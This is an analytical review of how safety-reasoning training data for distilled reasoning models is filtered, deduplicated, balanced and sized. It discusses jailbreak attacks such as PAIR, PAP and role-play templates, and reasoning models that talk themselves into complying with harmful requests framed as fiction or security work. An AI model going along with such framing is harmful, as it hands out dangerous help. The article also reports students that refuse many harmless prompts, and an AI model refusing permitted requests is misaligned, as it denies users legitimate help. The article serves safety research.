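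Requiring all five responses to pass lowers the share of unsafe responses in the dataset by leaving fewer prompts that R1-70B often answers unsafely. If Llama-Guard's errors are independent from one response to the next, the requirement doesn't make the chosen response to any one prompt more likely to be safe, because an unsafe response has the same chance of passing whether or not the other four pass.

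Suppose R1-70B answers half of the prompts in a pool safely 90% of the time and the other, harder half safely 50% of the time. With the error rates above, checking one response per prompt leaves a training set in which about 9% of the responses are unsafe. Requiring all five responses to pass halves that to 4.5%, but it also reduces the harder prompts from 40% of the training set to 12%. A more accurate classifier could remove unsafe responses without this loss.

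Jiang and colleagues used Llama-Guard both to filter the training data and to grade the trained students, which could inflate the measured gain. Llama-Guard found 63.6% of R1-7B's StrongREJECT responses unsafe before training, and a rough correction for its error rates puts the true figure at about 82%. If training had not made the model any safer, the share of unsafe responses that Llama-Guard misses would have had to rise from 23% to about 43% to produce the 17-point gain. That seems unlikely, but a smaller rise could account for part of the gain, and the paper doesn't use a second grader that could rule this out.

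Lee and colleagues had the same overlap, with Llama-Guard-3 as both the filter and the grader of harmful responses. As a check, they repeated the filtering with WildGuard, a different safety classifier, and kept Llama-Guard-3 as the grader. The safety averages of all seven students changed by about one point or less. Qwen3-8B's went from 4.5% to 5.1%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student's from 42.2% to 43.2%.

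This is reassuring about their own results, but less so about SafeChain's. With Qwen3-8B, the original filter had removed so little that replacing it could hardly have mattered. The R1 student is a more useful case because Llama-Guard-3 had rejected more than a tenth of its responses.

The two classifiers may also share blind spots. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated safety judges on answers from models that consult retrieved documents. Llama-Guard and WildGuard agreed most, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), while the other two pairs had 0.47 and 0.48. Grading with a less similar judge, or with people, would therefore be a stronger check than swapping one of these classifiers for the other. Averaged over many samples, the three judges mostly showed the same trends, so circular grading is more likely to distort the size of an improvement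 than its direction.

### Responses generated per example kept

SafeChain used 250,000 responses, each labeled by a classifier, to produce 40,000 examples, or 6.25 responses per example. STAR-1 needed 41 responses per example, from a much larger teacher. Jiang and colleagues estimate that SafeChain's full set of responses came to about 258 million tokens and that the cost was about $200, or half a cent per example.

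Llama-Guard had passed most of the discarded responses. Each of the 40,000 surviving prompts had five safe responses, and the team used only one, leaving 160,000 safe responses unused. Stopping at a prompt's first unsafe response would have reduced generation by at most 16%, because the surviving prompts would still need all five samples.

Checking one response per prompt instead of five would have kept at least as many prompts, since any prompt whose five responses all pass also passes on the first. This would have taken at most 1.25 responses per example kept. When instructed to refuse, Qwen3-8B needed just over one.

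## Removing hesitant reasoning, or prompting the teacher to avoid it

Fine-tuning a student only on safe responses can do little to protect it from jailbreaks. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) had R1 respond to harmful requests, kept only the responses that a safety classifier passed, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter R1 student on them. PAIR, an automated jailbreak attack, got unsafe responses to 66% of harmful requests before this training and 54% after.

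The team attributed much of this to traces in which R1 refuses but hesitates along the way. They tried filtering out those traces, and then giving R1 instructions meant to reduce them. The study appeared at ACL 2026 and is separate from *RealSafe-R1*, whose first author is also named Zhang.

### What the classifier passed

Zhang and colleagues combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, which wrap a question in a role-play or other framing, to make 4,000 prompts. They generated responses with R1, giving it no special instructions. They randomly selected 1,000 of the responses that passed the classifier, then added 100 harmless prompts from XSTest with R1's answers.

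They tested each student on 50 harmful requests in three versions. The first was the plain request. For the second, a method called PAP rewrote the request to make it more persuasive. For the third, PAIR used another language model to revise the request in response to the target's replies, with up to three attempts. Llama-Guard-3 graded the responses. A different classifier had filtered the training data, so this study avoids the circular grading that affects SafeChain.

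Training helped with plain requests, where the 7-billion-parameter student's unsafe responses fell from 60% to 20%. Under PAP they fell from 64% to 40%. The 12-point drop under PAIR is only six requests out of 50, or 1.2 standard errors, so it could be chance. Qwen3-14B gained even less under PAIR, which succeeded on 92% of requests before training and 90% after.

The classifier was ReasoningShield (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a pair of small Llama models fine-tuned to find harmful material in reasoning traces, where a dangerous detail can appear in the middle of a long passage that ends in a refusal. On traces from open reasoning models, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions reached F1 scores of 89.4% and 91.8%, compared with 72.8% for Llama-Guard-3. Poor detection therefore does not obviously explain the disappointing results under PAIR.

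Zhang and colleagues examined the traces and identified five risky patterns. Suppose a user asks how to forge a parking permit and wants the reply in the voice of a pirate captain:

| Pattern | Meaning | In the parking permit example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | The trace never acknowledges the harm | R1 plans the captain's speech as an ordinary writing task |
| Strong vacillation | R1 hesitates over the harmful request itself | R1 notes that forgery is illegal, then wonders whether a fictional captain could explain it anyway |
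| Weak vacillation | R1 rejects the harmful core but hesitates over harmless-looking framing | R1 decides not to explain forgery, then considers how to stay in character |
| Harmful additions | The trace includes useful details | R1 lists what a convincing copy would need before declining |
| Reasoning–answer inconsistency | The answer contradicts the trace | R1 concludes that it should refuse, then gives instructions |

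A trace with weak vacillation contains nothing dangerous. Li and colleagues define a trace as safe if it rejects a harmful request and poses no risk of misuse, so ReasoningShield is correct by their definition to pass a trace with weak vacillation.

Filtering roughly doubled the share of responses with weak vacillation, from about 33% of R1's raw responses to 66% of those that passed, while most of the other patterns became much rarer. Responses with weak vacillation must therefore have passed about twice as often as responses in general, so the filter can have passed no more than about half of all responses.

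### Filtering out the hesitation

To test whether weak vacillation was responsible, Zhang and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, label the patterns in each response. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter student on three alternative sets of 250 examples:

- responses that passed ReasoningShield;
- responses with no risky pattern except weak vacillation;
- responses with no risky pattern at all.

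Removing the other patterns but not weak vacillation brought no improvement. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45.0% to 21.0%.

The paper doesn't name the attacks behind these averages, but they are probably PAP and PAIR. With 50 requests per test, 45.0% and 21.0% are possible as averages of two tests (45 and 21 successes out of 100), but not as the result of a single test or the average of all three. The student trained on 1,000 examples from the same classifier averaged 47% on PAP and PAIR, but 30% or 37% if either is replaced with the plain requests.

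If so, the 24-point gap is 3.7 standard errors wide, treating all 100 results as independent. They aren't fully independent, because both attacks start from the same 50 requests, but using 50 results instead of 100 still gives 2.6 standard errors. Chance variation in the test prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, since the paper gives only one result for each set.

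Zhang and colleagues write that o3 identified the patterns accurately, but they give no figures, such as how often it agreed with human labels. The student's improved safety is some evidence that o3's labels were meaningful, because removing examples according to meaningless labels would probably not have made the student safer.

A bigger uncertainty is what o3's "weak vacillation" label covers. The paper defines the pattern as hesitation, but under the instructions given to o3, the label also covers responses that refuse without hesitating while keeping the requested persona, tone or output format. The experiment may therefore show that it is harmful to train on responses that adopt a jailbreak's framing, whether or not R1 hesitates.

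The result is also weaker evidence about the other four patterns than it seems. Only 6.6% of R1's responses had no risky pattern, and ReasoningShield passed between a quarter and a half of all R1's responses. If few responses combined weak vacillation with another pattern, removing the other patterns would have raised weak vacillation's share from 66% to between 71% and 83%. That increase could have cancelled out a real benefit from removing the other four.

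The strict filter may also have changed the mix of prompts, because a template that gives R1 a character to play seems more likely to produce weak vacillation than other templates. The team reports only attack success for the three sets, so the safest student may also have refused more harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues argue that weak vacillation teaches a student to comply partially with harmful requests. This is plausible because PAP and PAIR both work by changing how a request is framed. R1 can often stay in character while leaving out the harmful part, but a student with about a hundredth of the parameters may learn to stay in character without reliably learning what to leave out.

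*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) documents a related failure that occurs without deceptive framing from the user. Reasoning models recognised that a request was harmful, then complied after assuming the user was doing security work or asking about a hypothetical case. This is closer to strong vacillation, because the models reconsidered the harmful request itself.

Evidence from other models complicates the idea that wavering in a trace leads to unsafe answers. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for points where the traces of four open reasoning models switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They cut each trace off just before the switch and sampled 100 final responses from there. In about 74% of cases, at least 95 of the 100 responses already agreed on whether to refuse.

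They also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of the trace. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. If R1's students behave similarly, hesitant training examples may make a student less safe by making it readier to comply from the start, and the visible hesitation would be mostly a symptom of that readiness.

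### Instructing R1 to refuse outright

A 6.6% yield from 4,000 responses is about 264 examples, which is probably why the filtering experiment used sets of 250. Collecting 1,000 examples this way would take about 15,000 responses from R1, and o3 would have to label all of them unless a cheaper filter ran first. Zhang and colleagues considered this too expensive and changed R1's instructions instead.

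Zhang and colleagues tried two instructions for R1. One, from the RealSafe-R1 team, was to look for risks while thinking and refuse if they are very apparent. Zhang and colleagues' own "improved" instruction adds rules against hesitation. R1 must refuse immediately, in both the trace and the answer, without considering other ways to fulfil the request, even if the user presents it as fiction. A refusal must begin with "Sorry" so that the answer doesn't contradict the trace.

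ReasoningShield filtered the new responses as before, and each training set again had 1,000 of them plus the 100 harmless examples. The table shows percentages averaged over four students: Qwen3-14B and the R1 students with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

| Training data | PAIR success | Attack success, all three tests | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 58.8 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
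| R1, no instruction | 63.0 | 40.8 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| R1, RealSafe instruction | 26.0 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| R1, improved instruction | 13.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 62.7 |

Telling R1 to look for risks and refuse made the largest difference, cutting PAIR's success rate from 63% to 26%. The improved instruction halved it again. All four students did better with the improved instruction than with RealSafe's, by 6 to 20 points. Only one of those gaps is wider than two standard errors, but it would be somewhat surprising if all four went in the same direction by chance.

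The size of the benefit depends on the teacher. With R1 as the teacher, the improved instruction reduced PAIR's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter student from 54% to 12%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell only from 48% to 30%.

It is also unclear why the improved instruction works. It changes several things at once, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the risky patterns appear in the resulting responses. In one of their published examples, R1 plans to open its refusal with a playful phrase the user had requested, which o3 would count as weak vacillation under its instructions. The improved instruction therefore didn't eliminate the pattern, and some of its benefit may come from firmer refusals in general.

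For the 7-billion-parameter student, PAP and PAIR attacks succeeded on average 20% of the time with the RealSafe instruction and 8% with the improved one. The rate with strict filtering was 21%, assuming that this average covers the same two attacks. But strict filtering used 250 examples instead of 1,000, so this rough comparison can't show which approach would be better with the same number of examples.

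The difference in token use is clearer. R1's responses averaged 774 tokens without instructions, so at a yield of 6.6% the strict filter uses about 11,700 tokens of R1's output for each example it keeps. With the improved instruction, responses averaged 382 tokens. At least a quarter of them passed ReasoningShield, since the team drew 1,000 from 4,000, so each example took at most about 1,500 tokens. Using the instruction also doesn't require o3 to label responses.

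All of these training sets were filtered with ReasoningShield, so its own contribution is unknown. A builder using the improved instruction might get similar results without any classifier. Lee and colleagues' results leave the same question open.

The safer students refused more harmless requests. Average over-refusal rose from 1.9% without an instruction to 7.5% with the improved one, and Qwen3-14B reached 10.7%. The increase might have been larger on a different test, because the harmless training prompts and the 150 test prompts all came from XSTest.

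Average reasoning performance barely changed for two of the students trained with the improved instruction, but fell for two others. The 7-billion-parameter student's average went from 58.4% to 58.9%, and the 32-billion-parameter student's from 73.5% to 73.4%. The 8-billion-parameter student, which is based on Llama, fell from 47.2% to 41.9%, and Qwen3-14B fell from 80.0% to 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe reasoning performance as largely unaffected, which is fair for the first two students but not for the other two.

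Nearly all of Qwen3-14B's loss was on AIME and LiveCodeBench, which are small enough for chance to produce five-point differences. The Llama student's drop on MATH-500, from 63.8% to 56.4%, is 2.4 standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

The team may have run that student in an unusual way, though. Before any safety training, it solved 39.2% of AIME problems in their tests, compared with about 50% in tests by Guo and colleagues and by the RealSafe-R1 team. With the RealSafe instruction, its average reasoning score fell by only 0.9 points and Qwen3-14B's didn't change. A builder who cares most about reasoning might reasonably prefer that instruction, despite its weaker protection against PAIR.

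### Short traces and checklists

A shorter trace leaves less room for hesitation. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, as the teacher. For one dataset, they told it to consider the safety of the request in a short and precise trace before answering. For another, they had it fill in a template of eight harm categories, such as violence and privacy, marking each one yes or no.

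Here are the averages over the same four students, with the improved R1 data for comparison:

| Training data | Tokens per example | PAIR success | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, improved instruction | 397 | 13.0% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o, short traces | 155 | 13.5% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o, template traces | 176 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 64.1% |

The short examples were less than half as long as R1's and gave about the same protection. Template traces had the lowest attack success rate but the highest over-refusal, including 14.7% for Qwen3-14B. But PAIR succeeded slightly more often against the Llama student trained on template traces (16%) than against the one trained on R1's (14%).

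These comparisons change the teacher as well as the trace length, and the choice of teacher also affects the results. The 7-billion-parameter student had an average attack success rate of 14.7% over the three tests when trained on short traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 7.3% when trained on GPT-4o's. We can therefore conclude that long traces aren't necessary for good results on these tests, but not that shortening a given teacher's traces would leave safety unchanged.

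Zhang and colleagues compared examples of each type to see what the longer traces added. In all of them, the teacher analysed the request, checked it against a policy or a list of harms, and refused. R1's longer traces also considered other explanations for the request, such as curiosity, but these rarely changed R1's conclusion.

The results from Ri and colleagues are consistent with this. They cut traces off after the first 20% and sampled eight final responses from each. The responses nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, so that decision was mostly settled by the cutoff. Traces still matter in training, since three of Zhang and colleagues' four students were much less safe when their training examples had no reasoning.

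Short traces do not solve the problem of harmful requests framed as legitimate ones. In one published failure, a student trained on short traces accepted a harmful request as material for a film scene. Another student went through the template's categories and then complied because the user claimed an educational purpose. The 50 test requests are plainly harmful without their framing, so the tests do not cover requests whose harm depends on context, which may need more thought.

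The results give no reason for a filter to reward long or elaborate traces. STAR-1's judge penalised missing reasoning steps, but no experiment has shown that this makes students safer. Results from Lee and colleagues' longer instructions and from the length-based selection in *DataRx* suggest that elaboration may even do harm.

No direct evidence yet supports filtering for short traces either. ReasoningShield already tends to pass shorter responses, perhaps because longer ones have more places for harmful content to appear. R1's uninstructed responses averaged 774 tokens before filtering, and the 1,000 that the team sampled from those that passed averaged 566. To isolate the effect of length, a team could have one teacher write a long and a short trace for each prompt and train a student on each set. Even if short traces worked better, asking the teacher for them would take less compute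 than generating long ones and discarding most of them.

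## Deduplication, category balance and dataset size

Unlike judges and classifiers, which assess each response on its own, deduplication and balancing compare examples with one another. They discard some good examples because the dataset already has enough like them. STAR-1 used deduplication, balancing and a judge to reduce more than half a million prompts to 1,000.

### How STAR-1 removed repeated prompts

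WildJailbreak and BeaverTails supplied about 84% of the 529,816 prompts in STAR-1's 18 sources. The sources overlap heavily because several reuse prompts from others. For example, PKU-SafeRLHF takes prompts from BeaverTails, which takes some of its own from a collection of attacks on Anthropic's models. At least four more of the 18 sources draw on that collection.

Wang and colleagues removed repeated prompts in three steps. One of these, n-gram matching, finds prompts that share a run of *n* consecutive words. They used runs of five or six words for large or low-quality sources, and seven or eight for small or high-quality ones. Shorter runs remove more prompts. The paper doesn't specify whether one shared run is enough to discard a prompt. If it is, five words is very strict, because a question about forging passports and one about stealing cars would count as repeats if both contained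 "what is the best way".

The next step, TF-IDF cosine similarity, ignores word order. It gives each word in a prompt a weight, which is higher if the word is frequent in that prompt and lower if many other prompts contain it. "Passport" therefore counts for much more than "the". With the weights of two prompts written as vectors *a* and *b*, their similarity is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

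The similarity score is 0 for prompts with no words in common and 1 for prompts with the same words in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6. Two prompts of five equally weighted words each would reach that threshold if they shared three words.

Sentence-embedding similarity can detect paraphrases. A small language model turns each prompt into a vector that reflects its meaning, and the same formula compares the vectors, now with a threshold of 0.7. "How do I forge a passport?" and "Steps for making a fake travel document" share no important words, but their embeddings would probably be close.

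These steps left 40,961 prompts, or 7.7%. The paper doesn't report how many each step removed.

The clearest benefit of deduplication is that it saves compute. R1 generated a response to every remaining prompt, so without deduplication it would have generated 13 times as many responses.

It is less obvious that removing repeats makes a student safer, especially when the final set is so small. If the original prompts fell into equal groups of about 13 near-copies, a random 1,000 of them would contain only about 11 near-copy pairs. Real groups are uneven, which makes repeats more common, but a small random sample may still have few.

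### Keeping test questions out of the training data

Wang and colleagues also used all three steps to remove training prompts that were too similar to test prompts. The thresholds were the same, except that n-gram matching always used runs of eight words.

Decontamination removes test questions from the training data so that the evaluation stays accurate. A student that has trained on a test question may refuse it because it has learned that particular question, so the refusal is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. Decontamination is therefore worth doing even if it does not change the student's behaviour. If the safety rate falls afterwards, the earlier figure may have been too high.

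This step was particularly important for STAR-1 because WildJailbreak is both its largest source and one of its tests. But any WildJailbreak prompts left in the training data probably use many of the same tricks as the test prompts, so STAR-1 may share some of SafeChain's advantage on that test.

Repeats within a test are a separate problem. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, are near-identical to another prompt in the set, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. A model that refuses one of a pair will probably refuse the other, so the usual standard error, which treats all 520 prompts as independent, is too small. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this by testing on a 50-prompt subset of AdvBench chosen to exclude repeats.

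### The balancing rule

The judge passed 2,368 of STAR-1's examples. To decide which of these to drop, Wang and colleagues gave each example *x* a discard score:

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} s \times c & \text{when } s \ge \bar{s} \text{ and } c \ge \bar{c}, \\ 0 & \text{in every other case.} \end{cases}$$

Here *s* is the share of the current dataset that comes from the same source as *x*, *c* is the share in the same harm category, and the bars mark the average shares. They removed the example with the highest score, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until 1,000 examples were left. The paper calls the score a probability, but the rule always removes the top-scoring example.

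Suppose a dataset has 100 examples from four sources in four categories, so sources and categories each have an average share of 25%. Source A has 50 examples, B has 30, C has 12 and D has 8. There are 40 examples about crime, 30 about violence, 20 about privacy and 10 about self-harm.

| Example | Source share | Category share | Discard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A, crime | 50% | 40% | 0.20 |
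| Source A, violence | 50% | 30% | 0.15 |
| Source B, crime | 30% | 40% | 0.12 |
| Source A, self-harm | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Source C, crime | 12% | 40% | 0 |

The rule first removes crime examples from source A. After ten removals, crime and violence each have 30 of the remaining 90 examples, and the rule starts removing examples from both. Examples with the same source and category always have the same score, and the paper doesn't explain how the rule breaks these ties.

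STAR-1 is more balanced after this step but still uneven. A perfectly even set would have 125 examples per category and about 56 per source. The rule can only remove examples, so a category with fewer than 125 after judging stays below its even share. At least five sources started with only 100 prompts each. For any of these to reach an even share, more than half of its prompts would have had to survive deduplication and then get full marks from the judge, which passed only 5.8% of examples overall. Wang and colleagues accepted the imbalance because they put quality first.

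Wang and colleagues didn't train a student on data without deduplication or without balancing. The AAAI version of their paper, which describes the same pipeline, has no such experiment either, so the effect of each step on safety is unknown. Balancing would be easy to test by comparing a student trained on STAR-1 with one trained on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the 2,368 that passed the judge.

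### Tests of prompt diversity in other datasets

No published study of safety reasoning data seems to isolate the effect of deduplication or category balance. The closest experiments use ordinary safety data, whose responses contain no reasoning traces.

*TRIDENT* (2025) describes a dataset of harmful instructions designed to be varied, and tests two less varied versions of it. In one, a language model rewrote the instructions in simpler words while keeping their intent. The other consisted of instructions with high Self-BLEU, which means they share many word sequences. Llama models trained on the more varied data were safer. The Self-BLEU version is close to a test of near-duplicates, but prompts with similar wording also tend to be about similar things, so the models trained on it may have been less safe because their data covered fewer kinds of harm.

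Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared five ways of selecting 1,200 examples from TRIDENT's 26,000-example core set. They trained the same Llama model, which had no earlier safety training, on each selection.

Three of the methods used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as fraud. Li and colleagues counted a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on safety prompts than on general ones. The three methods chose prompts to cover the fewest of these features, the most, or the most per word. The other two methods were random selection and k-means, which groups prompts by meaning and picks representatives of each group. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

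| Selection method | S-Eval, jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench, jailbreaks | S-Eval, plain | SALAD-Bench, plain | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.3 | 19.7 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 |
| Fewest features | 26.4 | 21.8 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 13.2 |
| K-means | 24.4 | 17.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Most features | 16.9 | 11.8 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| Most features per word | 17.3 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 8.9 |

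Choosing the prompts with the most features per word cut the average by about a third compared with random selection, so the choice of prompts can matter at a fixed dataset size. Li and colleagues attribute the reduction to wider coverage of risks, and cite the poor result from covering the fewest features as evidence.

That second argument is weak. Covering the fewest features was no worse on average than random selection, and it was better on plain requests. K-means, the most conventional of the five diversity methods, beat random selection by only about a point. Prompt length may explain part of the pattern. Maximising features without adjusting for length favours long prompts, and this selection did better on jailbreaks but worse on plain requests. Li and colleagues didn't report over-refusal for the five selections, so some of the safer students may just have been more cautious.

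One of the most effective reasoning datasets is extremely repetitive by STAR-1's standards. Zhang and colleagues built its prompts from 200 harmful questions and 20 jailbreak templates, so in a set of 1,000, each question appears about five times and each template about 50 times. Most jailbreak templates are much longer than eight words, so STAR-1's n-gram matching might have left only about 20 of these prompts, one per template.

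Even so, PAIR succeeded on only 12% of requests when the 7-billion-parameter student had trained on this data with the improved instruction, compared with 42% for the student trained on STAR-1. The two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to repetition, although seeing one question in several disguises could plausibly teach a student to ignore the disguise. The result suggests that strict deduplication isn't necessary for good protection against this attack.

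*Primus* (2025), a study of training data for cybersecurity models, tested deduplication with dataset size held constant. Removing duplicates from 1.21 billion tokens of web text left 0.23 billion. The control was a random sample of the original text, also 0.23 billion tokens, with duplicates left in. A Llama model trained for two passes on the deduplicated text did clearly better on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions than one trained the same way on the control. This was further pretraining on web pages, so the result may not carry over to a small set of refusals, but the same design would work for safety traces.

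### How much safety is lost with a smaller dataset

A strict filter makes sense only if a student model doesn't need most of the examples. Several teams have compared a full dataset with a much smaller random sample of it. The table gives average safety rates, but the tests used for SafeChain differ from those used for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Student | Sample size | Full size | Safety rate, sample | Safety rate, full |
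|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | R1 1.5B | 1,000 | 40,000 | 66.1% | 71.3% |
| SafeChain | R1 7B | 1,000 | 40,000 | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,400 | 19,000 | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | Qwen3.5 9B | 2,400 | 19,000 | 94.9% | 97.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,400 | 26,000 | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| TRIDENT-Core | Qwen3.5 9B | 2,400 | 26,000 | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| WildJailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,400 | 262,000 | 82.3% | 89.3% |
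| WildJailbreak | Qwen3.5 9B | 2,400 | 262,000 | 89.8% | 89.9% |

Wang and colleagues ran the SafeChain comparison, and Li and colleagues ran the others. The full dataset did better in every comparison, but usually not by much. Training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples gave about 85% of the improvement from training on all 40,000.

Nearly all of the smaller student's 5.2-point gain from the full SafeChain dataset came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 prompts. On StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, the smaller student did slightly worse with 40,000 examples than with 1,000. Counting all 1,033 test prompts equally reduces the gaps to 2.7 points for the smaller student and 2.9 for the larger, about 1.5 standard errors each. Both are much smaller than the gaps between top-scoring and middling STAR-1 examples.

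However, SafeChain may understate the value of more data. The five-of-five rule had already removed most of the prompts that were difficult for R1-70B, so the other 39,000 examples may have added little new information.

Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter student on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples and concluded that 1,000 were enough for strong protection. Attack success was much lower with 1,000 examples than with 100, and over-refusal was slightly higher. Reasoning ability was stable at every size.

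Results on other reasoning data are similar. The traces in the ReSA dataset, from *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), first summarise the answer the model would give, then check that summary against a safety policy. Training on 500 random examples could give results comparable to training on all 80,426. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports a similar result with 700 selected examples.

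A random 500 examples from ReSA would still be quite varied, so the result doesn't mean that any 500 examples would work. The sample would contain about 77 plain harmful requests, 142 disguised ones and 281 harmless prompts. About 105 of the 500 would be prompts made with three jailbreak methods that Cao and colleagues added to the original WildJailbreak collection.

One comparison suggests that more data can help. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 1,000 examples generated with the RealSafe instruction, and also tested the RealSafe-R1 models, which had trained on 15,000 examples from the same teacher and instruction. Attacks succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model 14.7% of the time after training on 1,000 examples, and 3.3% after 15,000. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.3% and 5.3%. But the two training sets also used different prompts, and only the smaller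 set came with harmless examples. The 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model refused 36.0% of harmless requests, compared with 5.3% for the model trained on 1,000 examples, so much of its extra safety could come from refusing more requests in general.

### Separating examples from training steps

Most of these comparisons change the amount of training along with the number of examples. If Wang and colleagues used their default five passes for both SafeChain sets, training on the full set took about 39 times as many weight updates as training on the sample. Li and colleagues kept the recipe fixed, so the ratio of updates for WildJailbreak was about 109.

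Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of passes or updates. If the number of passes was fixed and every set included their usual 100 harmless examples, the largest set involved about ten times as many updates as the smallest, and its ratio of harmful to harmless examples was 20 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. Any of these differences could explain the weaker protection from 100 examples.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports training a small Qwen chat model on between 100 and 63,094 preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better), using a fixed recipe. The paper describes the results as a measure of practical scaling, not of data quantity alone.

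To separate the two, a team could train on the small set for more passes, until both students had made the same number of updates. Repeating a few examples many times might cause overfitting, but in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a model trained for 50 passes on 500 random examples with traces came within 3% of the performance of one trained on the full dataset. That was a guard model, which labels content as safe or harmful instead of answering requests, so a student that has to refuse and still reason well might tolerate repetition less.

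## Refusals and benign examples: what changes over-refusal

When Zhang and colleagues built RealSafe-R1, they kept only responses in which R1 refused, and they included no harmless prompts. The resulting students are very safe on plain harmful requests, but some also refuse most harmless requests that sound dangerous. Either choice could be responsible. Builders could relax the refusal check to address the first, or address the second by adding benign examples, which pair a harmless prompt with a helpful answer.

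### RealSafe-R1's refusal check

RealSafe-R1 used prompts labelled unsafe in one safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and jailbreaks from another, JailbreakV-28k. It included only prompts with clearly unacceptable intentions. When R1 was given written safety policies, as in STAR-1, it sometimes got around them by assigning an unsafe request to a less restrictive category. With clearly harmful prompts, R1 could simply be told to refuse any evident risk.

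They then removed every response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 examples with direct requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks. The paper doesn't report how they detected refusals or how many responses they removed.

A refusal check makes different mistakes from a safety classifier. If a user asks how to get revenge on a bully and R1 suggests talking to a teacher without declining the request, a classifier would probably pass the response, but a refusal check would discard it. The refusal check would also pass a response that declines only after listing dangerous details in the reasoning trace, and the team describes no separate check for such responses.

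The check may also remove useful examples. The team told R1 to follow the user's request if it saw no clear risk, so R1 might reasonably have answered a borderline prompt that was labelled unsafe. The check would have deleted that answer. The student is therefore trained on 15,000 requests that are all met with refusals.

The table shows each student before and after training. The StrongREJECT column gives the 0-to-1 score for compliance with unmodified harmful requests, and the other columns give the percentage of XSTest prompts that the student fully refused.

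| Student | StrongREJECT score | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 |
| 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 |
| 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 |
| 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 |
| 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 |

The StrongREJECT score fell to 0.00 at every model size. The students also resisted jailbreaks much better, with scores under the PAIR attack falling from 0.48–0.73 to 0.02–0.27.

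The 32-billion-parameter student's refusals of safe prompts nearly quadrupled, and included a refusal to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?" The 7-billion-parameter student fully answered fewer than one safe prompt in ten. The team describes the effect on safe prompts as "a slight increase" in refusals, which is hard to accept even for the 32-billion-parameter student.

Training made the larger students better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The gap between the 32-billion-parameter student's refusal rates on unsafe and safe prompts grew from 22 percentage points to 62. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the gap shrank from 27 points to 9, and it seems to have learned mainly to refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

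Size probably does not fully explain the differences in over-refusal, because the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students differ greatly despite being almost the same size. DeepSeek made the two worst students from Qwen models specialised in mathematics, and the 8-billion-parameter student from a general Llama model. A mathematics model may have less information about which ordinary requests are harmless, though nobody has tested this.

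The 88.8% figure also depends heavily on how the test was run. Zhang and colleagues, the separate team that studied hesitant traces, tested the same 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model on 150 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and found that it refused 36.0%. The choice of prompts can't explain the difference, because only about 28 of the 250 prompts escaped a full refusal in the first test, while 96 of the 150 did in the later one. The two teams sampled responses differently and may also have graded them differently. For the 32-billion-parameter model, their results were much closer, at 18.8% and 16.0%.

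The RealSafe-R1 team didn't train a student without the refusal check, so the check's effect is unknown. They suggest that the over-refusal may come from the lack of benign examples, and a comparison with STAR-1 offers some support. STAR-1 also has only harmful prompts, but its judge didn't specifically require a refusal. In the later test by Zhang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 student refused 34.0% of harmless requests, about the same as RealSafe-R1. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a similar 36.4%.

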